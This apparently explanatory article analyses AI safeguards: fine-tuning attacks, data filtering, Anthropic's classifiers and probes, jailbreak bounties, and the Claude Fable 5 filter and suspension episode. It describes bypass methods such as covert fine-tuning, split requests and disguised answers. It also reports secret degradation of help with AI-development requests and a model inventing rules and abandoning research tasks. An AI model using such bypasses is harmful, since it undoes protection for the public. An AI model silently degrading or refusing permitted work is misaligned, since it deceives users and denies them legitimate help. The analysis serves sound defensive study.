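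In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got the same effect without any code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. Each dataset produced broad misbehaviour, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. This matters to ordinary operators because many companies have old records of bad advice, while few would train an assistant on sabotaged code. A bank that fine-tuned its assistant on transcripts of salespeople misleading customers might get a model that also misbehaves on subjects unrelated to banking.

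These rates are for questions the researchers picked to reveal the problem, and Betley and colleagues found it less often on a wider set. The researchers also used training data in which every answer was bad. A few misleading transcripts among thousands of good ones may do no noticeable harm. An operator can check for the problem by asking the model open-ended questions about unrelated topics before and after fine-tuning and having someone read the answers.

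### What a provider can screen

A company that sells fine-tuning on a closed model can inspect the customer's training file, test the tuned model before releasing it, and keep filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Inspecting the file should catch a customer who uploads a thousand recipes for explosives, but it won't catch the datasets in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study that contain nothing harmful.

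A provider's checks can also miss a customer who is hiding something. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which no single example looked harmful and used it to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. The resulting model complied with 99% of harmful requests written in a disguised form. Standard safety tests missed the problem because they use plain language. OpenAI has had two years to improve its checks, so the figure is weak evidence of how its service would perform today. But the experiment is a good reason for a provider to keep monitoring a tuned model after it has passed its tests.

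People who download an open-weight model can use it without going through a provider. They can also deliberately remove its trained refusals, and they regularly publish the altered copies.

### Leaving the material out from the start

If training can only cover up what a model knows, a developer can try to keep it from learning the material at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the text used in the first, long stage of training, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. A quick search flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a classifier then decided which of those to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

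The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else measured. The missing knowledge was still hard to restore after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Defences added after the main training had failed at least ten times sooner. With R1, by contrast, Perplexity only had to change how the model responded, because it already contained information about what happened in Tiananmen Square. Someone who wants a filtered model to answer questions about pathogens has to find the material and train the model on it.

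Claims about tamper resistance have often failed under outside testing. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The paper provides a shared set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safety.

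The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the people who built the filter, so the same caution applies. The result may hold up better than most, because an attacker can't uncover knowledge that the weights never contained. But the number of steps is a crude measure. Each step used about 30,000 tokens, for a total of 300 million, and an attacker with better material or larger steps might need fewer steps.

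The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the conversation. The filtering was meant to preserve general skill in reading and reasoning, and a model with that skill can work with facts it didn't learn in training. An assistant that can search the web may therefore find the material its developer removed from the training data. The protection is greatest when the model has no access to outside sources and its user doesn't already have the dangerous documents.

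Filtering also has drawbacks that the 1% figure doesn't include. The developer must choose what to leave out before the most expensive part of training, and can't filter the training data of a model that already exists. Everyone who uses the model gets the same gaps in its knowledge, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. The classifier will drop some harmless documents and keep some dangerous ones, and the developer may not discover the mistakes until training is over.

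Most operators of restricted assistants can't use this method because they don't train general models. It also suits some restrictions much better than others. A developer might be able to leave most writing about enhancing viruses out of the training data without doing much harm to the rest of the model. But it could hardly leave out everything about knives and matches just because a toy maker might later build a teddy bear on the model.

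## Separate filters around the model: Anthropic's classifier experiments

An operator who can't change what a model has learned can still filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of such filters, which it built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The filters are aimed mainly at universal bypasses, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that these are the most dangerous kind, because a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

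### From written rules to a filter

The process starts with two lists of rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. One describes forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The other describes permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and helps keep the filters from blocking too much.

A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions and answers in every category. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known bypasses. Contractors supply harmless questions. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for anyone to ask about it.

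Anthropic used the examples to fine-tune two more language models as input and output classifiers. The output classifier reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. After each token t, it estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if pₜ passes a threshold. Its training minimises this loss:

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is large when a prediction is confident and wrong. L_next measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term. Every partial answer has the same label as the whole, so the classifier learns to recognise early signs that an answer will be harmful, which matters because it can't remove text the user has already read.

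### A strict prototype and a practical version

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. It recruited them through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded the replies, and a question counted as answered if the reply had at least half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's reply.

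None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions. Counting only replies as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six, even across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on these attempts, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to release. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but only because a flaw in the surrounding software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the problem.

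The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 automatically generated bypass attempts, according to its research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than the average suggests.

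The thousands of hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, so they aren't evidence about the practical version. Sharma and colleagues tested that version on a fixed set of attempts, and no one revised the ones that failed. They also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own collection of bypasses, within limits on false alarms, so the 4.4% may be somewhat too low.

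### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a version of Claude guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

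Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated users who kept setting them off. But one universal bypass in 300,000 exchanges is much worse than it sounds, because someone who has found a strategy can reuse or publish it. The next person's chance of success may then be close to 100% until the developer fixes the weakness.

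The focus on universal bypasses also leaves out partial ones. Willison was disappointed that the first exercise had set a universal bypass as its goal, since a strategy that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a partial defence, using a simplified model in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of detailed answers at all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the attacker in this model still gets partial information at the steps without a detailed answer, and a capable person might fill in the rest from a textbook.

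A graded scale would address part of Willison's objection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has drafted one for bypasses that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores a bypass from zero to three on each of four measures: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

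### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate filters for prompts and responses. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that made no sense without the question. Each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, so it could miss a meaning that depended on both.

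Such attacks also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. One reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may therefore get bad instructions. But the gap between the two results suggests that somebody could find a bypass that does even less damage to the answers.

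To fix this, Anthropic used an exchange classifier, which checks the question and then keeps checking it together with the answer. It caught more than the old pair of classifiers but used 50% more computing. To reduce that, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front to screen all traffic. The smaller one passed about 10% on to the larger one, and only the larger one could refuse.

The final design replaces the smaller classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The IBM researchers' probe for single-subject models made one decision about a request before the model answered. Anthropic's makes a new prediction at each token of the exchange:

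pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

The list ψₜ contains the activations from all the model's layers at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example with two of Google's Gemma models, a probe on the larger one needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the smaller one as a separate filter would need about 8 billion.

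A single alarming word can raise the score of a probe this simple too much, so the training averages its scores over 16 tokens. Harmful and harmless answers can also begin identically. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, before anything harmful appears. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to exp(zₜ/τ), where zₜ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. Positions that look harmless then count for very little, and training penalizes confident false alarms heavily. A smaller τ makes this effect stronger.

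When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. The table compares the four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

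| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

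The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original filters.

Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the first study. In the newer comparison, the old design's refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

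The bypass rates are only weak evidence that the final design is more robust than the old one. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the final design's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the bounty rules changed between tests.

No participant found a universal bypass of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. In the public challenge, finding one had taken about 3,700 hours of combined effort. At that rate, participants would find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses of the earlier two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

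### One million sessions

Suppose a service has one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a filter that catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful sessions and misses one. It also stops 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or 9,999. Let b be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The proportion of its refusals that are correct is:

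b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f) = 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%

This filter turns away about 101 people who did nothing wrong for every harmful session it stops, because only one session in 10,000 is harmful. For half of its refusals to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about one harmless session in 10,000. The homework helper that blocked questions about alcohol had a less accurate filter but made far fewer mistakes per correct refusal, because one in a hundred of its questions was forbidden. It may be acceptable to turn away 9,999 people to stop 99 serious attempts to make a nerve agent, but it would be unreasonable for a bank to turn away that many to avoid questions about prehistory.

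Anthropic's two-stage design makes sense given these numbers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which would be 55,000 of the million sessions. Refusing them all would ruin the service, but checking them again takes little computation and users don't have to notice. At the final refusal rate of 0.05%, the system would stop about 500 sessions. Even if these included 99 of the 100 harmful ones, about four in five refusals would still be mistakes. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the rate per query rather than per session.

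### When two layers fail together

Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another. The protection depends on whether the holes line up. For two filters that can each block a request:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400, get past both. If the second filter instead misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 2.5% get past both, and adding the second filter halves the number of successful attacks instead of cutting it by 95%.

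Filters often share weaknesses. A company may train them on the same examples or build them from the same model, so a language that is rare in the training data could cause errors in all of them. Attackers also look for attacks that get past every filter at once. Anthropic's original classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately, but an attack that disguised both the question and the answer could get past both.

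Anthropic's figures show that layers can still help a great deal. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attempts from the first exercise, 14% succeeded against Claude with only its safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attempts that still succeeded with the input classifier in place. The study doesn't report how the output classifier performed alone on the same attempts, so readers can't tell how independent the two were.

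Cunningham and colleagues tested the newer system's probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe seems to pick up on different signs than the classifiers do, perhaps because it reads the model's activations instead of the text. But the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to fool a probe, so the results don't show whether its mistakes would stay different once attackers adapted to it.

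Adding layers also affects false alarms. If either of two independent filters can refuse, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, together they flag 1.99%. In a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first flags, so false alarms fall, but anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. With two independent stages that each catch 95% of attacks, a cascade would catch only about 90%. This is why Anthropic set its first stage to flag far more traffic than the system would refuse.

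### What outside testers found

Anthropic designed these filters, set the questions and decided which bypasses counted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI said it had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested. Answers obtained through these bypasses were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

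AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over seven hours and a new attack to break the second. AISI credits such progress partly to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers. However, it didn't name the two systems, and two are too few to establish a trend.

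The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge were spread over 339 people, an average of about 11 hours each, which is much closer to AISI's seven. Many of those people probably had much less experience than AISI's staff, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Its tests also measure whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answer.

Protection against one kind of request doesn't carry over to others. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and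 its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

Newer systems have also failed. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. In February 2026 AISI announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

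When software searches for bypasses, money is a more useful measure of effort than human hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of finding a universal bypass for each of four leading models. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 on each. Claude Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

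AISI's experts also invent new attacks, so this doesn't contradict their findings. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor, because a model that passes has resisted only public techniques. The large differences between companies also limit what any one company's filter can achieve. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, if Grok has the knowledge to help.

Perfect filters may be impossible. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of what a fixed set of mathematical rules can prove, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). It doesn't show how to find the prompt or how long the search will take. Vassilev recommends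 constant testing and updating until finding a new bypass takes more resources than attackers have, along with plans to limit the damage when one succeeds.

### The same policy in English and Farsi

Few operators could afford to build filters as Anthropic did. A cheaper method is to give a ready-made language model a written policy and have it judge each answer. In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested whether such a filter gives the same verdict when the policy is in another language.

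The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or asylum officers might ask and had them translated into Farsi. Three general models each answered all 60 versions, producing 180 answers. Three filters, FlowJudge, Glider and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, then judged every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. Ideally, the language of the policy would not change a filter's judgment.

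Glider's two scores for the same answer differed by at least two points, on a scale from zero to four, in 78 of the 180 cases (43%). GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, changed its verdict in about 15% of cases on average over three runs. In one set of 30 English answers, GPT-5-nano failed 11 under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while a human judge passed all 30.

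FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more in only three cases. But it was also more lenient than the human judge, and a filter that scores nearly everything highly will look consistent in any language. Its scores were further from the human's for Farsi answers than for English ones. An operator therefore has to check that a filter's verdicts are correct as well as consistent.

Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the filters' inconsistency could be random variation that would also appear if the same policy were applied twice. One of the authors, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, marked the answers by hand, but another expert might have marked some differently. The results also apply only to the three filters tested. Anthropic included translations in its classifiers' training examples, which may make the classifiers less sensitive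 to language, though neither of its papers reports results by language.

The filters' written explanations were sometimes wrong too. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it, and FlowJudge wrongly described another as discouraging medical care. The filters also confidently judged whether legal information was correct, though they couldn't look anything up. These mistakes were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

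A general safety filter may miss advice that is dangerous only for some users. Telling someone who has lost a passport to contact their embassy is normally good advice, but it could put a political refugee in danger by alerting the government they fled. The operator has to add a rule to the policy against giving political refugees this advice.

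## Claude Fable 5: one model released with and without filters

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one language model under two names. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while a small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity filters off. Anthropic said the underlying model was the same, so the two releases differ only in safeguards and who can get an account.

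In April Anthropic had given an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for a wider release. The public version came less than three months after that decision, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic relied on the new filters to justify the change.

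### A weaker model takes over

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. At launch, the classifiers targeted cybersecurity requests, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Fable 5 into a competing model.

This fallback makes a false alarm much less harmful to the user. If an Opus answer is worth 80% as much to a user as a Fable answer, five wrong diversions lose about as much value as one wrong refusal, so Anthropic can flag more requests. A malicious user whom the filter catches gets only what Opus 4.8 would have told him. As with Rauba and colleagues' adjustable models, though, a request that the classifier misses still reaches the full model.

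Anthropic said that fallback happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for some users. If 3% of sessions concerned security or biology, Anthropic could divert every one of them and stay below 5%. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

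Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to Opus. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged text may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. Long conversations tended to loosen the AI toys' restrictions, whereas here one flagged passage can keep a user away from Fable 5, the stronger model.

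Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation. On the API, automatic switching is off unless the customer sets it up. A blocked API request returns a success code and a reason for stopping, so software that checks only for errors could mistake a block for an empty answer. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to make organised attacks on the filters more expensive.

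### Limits that users could not see

The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the models, described another restriction. If a request was about developing frontier language models, the system would make its help less effective without telling the user. Willison described a "huge outcry".

*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the company's later account of the limits. They covered work such as building systems for the first stage of training, linking many computers to train one model, and designing AI chips. Possible ways of applying them included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adjusting its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

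One reason to hide a limit is that attackers can work out where it lies if they see every block, but may not notice it if their answers only get slightly worse. But an honest engineer can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and may spend days looking for a bug that the system introduced. Anthropic would also hear about fewer false alarms, because people don't complain about blocks they can't see.

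Anthropic ended the practice on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged in this category now fall back visibly, like other flagged requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category, which it has not done.

The episode left some users suspicious. In November, after complaints about unfinished tasks, Anthropic representative Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage people's work. He blamed excessive caution, saying the model makes up rules during a long task and then follows them too strictly. Anthropic's own tests had found a similar problem in Mythos 5.2, a later version. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions.

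Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have a new restriction on AI development, this time in their training. Anthropic said it had held back certain abilities that could directly speed up creating new AI systems, without intending to affect ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. Because both products run on the same model, vetting alone won't restore those abilities for Mythos users.

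### What Anthropic knew at launch

Before the release, outside participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity filters and found no universal bypass. That is fairly short compared with the 3,700 hours it took to find one in the 2025 public challenge. Outside testing organisations found none on long tasks either, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

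One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 published bypass techniques. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short task and could restart or go back whenever the filters blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. The attacker apparently still succeeded on some simple tasks, since Anthropic's report of no successes covered only more complex and realistic ones.

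The company therefore expected people to find bypasses. It aimed to make them narrow, or so slow and expensive to find that it could detect the attackers first. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

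According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and API on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days and the public suspension about 19. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there.

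Social media posts claim that Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 a second time, but this remains unverified. The update log on Anthropic's launch post lists one suspension and one return.

Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said the letter cited national security authorities but didn't describe the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. It later said the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

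An export control was a poor fit for this problem because it restricted users by nationality, and a bypass works equally well for an American criminal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as an escalation in Washington's use of export controls on frontier AI, and advises companies to consider whether they need to check where their users are from. The less filtered model came back first, for American organisations that Anthropic already knew. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had access as about whether the filters worked.

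### Was the bypass narrow?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company said that if a finding like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

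It says Fable 5 blocked such work because the filters have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only a strong bypass would let dangerous ones through. As a simplified example, suppose every request has a risk score from 0 to 100, dangerous requests start at 70, and a bypass makes any request look 20 points safer. A filter that blocks scores of 60 or more would let through disguised requests with true scores below 80, including some dangerous ones. A filter that blocks scores of 40 or more would let through only those with true scores below 60, so none would be dangerous.

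Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it gets only into this margin, and it classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Claims on social media of more serious bypasses are unverified. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks only one dangerous behaviour, unlike a universal one. FAR.AI's automated search in July found no universal bypass.

The safety margin protects better against some attacks than others. A disguise absent from the classifier's training data may hide a very dangerous request as completely as a mild one, instead of lowering both requests' scores by 20 points.

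Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report is also limited. It showed that other models could match the report's results, but the report covered only the vulnerabilities that the researchers happened to try. A better test would use the same technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If the technique worked on those flaws, it would be serious even if the first examples were unremarkable. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to its new models, but its posts don't describe a test of this kind.

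The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. In its 12 June statement, the company mentioned only the finding of known, minor vulnerabilities. It first mentioned the code in its 30 June post, where it still described the work as routine and defensive. Yet in its detailed list of what the filters should stop, Anthropic put exploit development in the high-risk group that it meant to block. By that standard the filter failed, even if the attacker gained very little.

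Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques. Tom's Hardware also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

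After two and a half weeks, the government accepted a filter aimed at a single technique. This fits Anthropic's view of the bypass better than a more alarming one, because such a filter would be a strange remedy for a broad weakness. But officials may have had evidence or reasons they didn't share.

### Grading a bypass

The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score each bypass on the same four measures as the Frontier Model Forum's draft: capability gain (how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already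 available), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if the bypass has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly, but the same bypass, producing the same behaviour, would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

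The rule seems right for judging how much harm a bypass could do. Under it, the bypass that led to a worldwide suspension would be CJS-0, by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because its product has just been suspended, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

Measuring capability gain poses two difficulties. Reviewers have to estimate what a technique could achieve, often knowing only what one team did with it. The gain is also measured against whatever tools are widely available, so a competitor that releases a strong model with weak filters lowers the score of everyone else's bypasses. According to the scale, the developer with the best filters would then have less reason to fix bypasses.

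### Legitimate work sent to Opus

Anthropic's list of what the cybersecurity filters should block makes it easier to judge complaints like Lee's. It has four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Hired break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
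| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, security training | Allow |

Incident response is in the list's benign group, so by that standard the filters were wrong to divert Lee's routine work. Other cases are harder because they depend on whether other models could find the same flaw, and the classifier has to act before anyone knows what the flaw is.

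The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return in July increased false alarms in routine coding and debugging. AInauten, a news aggregator, repeats an unverified claim from the site Geeky Gadgets that the model scored roughly 10 points lower on a test called Apex Sway after its return than in June.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on 1 September, contains a more useful comparison, though it too comes from the company. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both products use the same model, so the filters are the most likely cause of the gap, apart from chance variation between runs. When Fable's cybersecurity filters flagged a task, Opus 4.8 completed it. The gap could have been larger if each flagged task had scored zero.

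A five-point loss on a general coding test would matter little to most programmers, but this one mainly affects people whose work resembles an attack, and some of them considered leaving Claude. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because useful and dangerous research can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic said that without a very broad filter, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The filter allowed an earlier release for other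 users, but people who asked about their lab results got Opus instead of Fable 5.

### Access for vetted users

For professionals, Anthropic checks the person instead of the request. It runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, for biology. Each program removes only the restrictions that hinder work in the applicant's field, so the cybersecurity filters still apply to a vetted biologist. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

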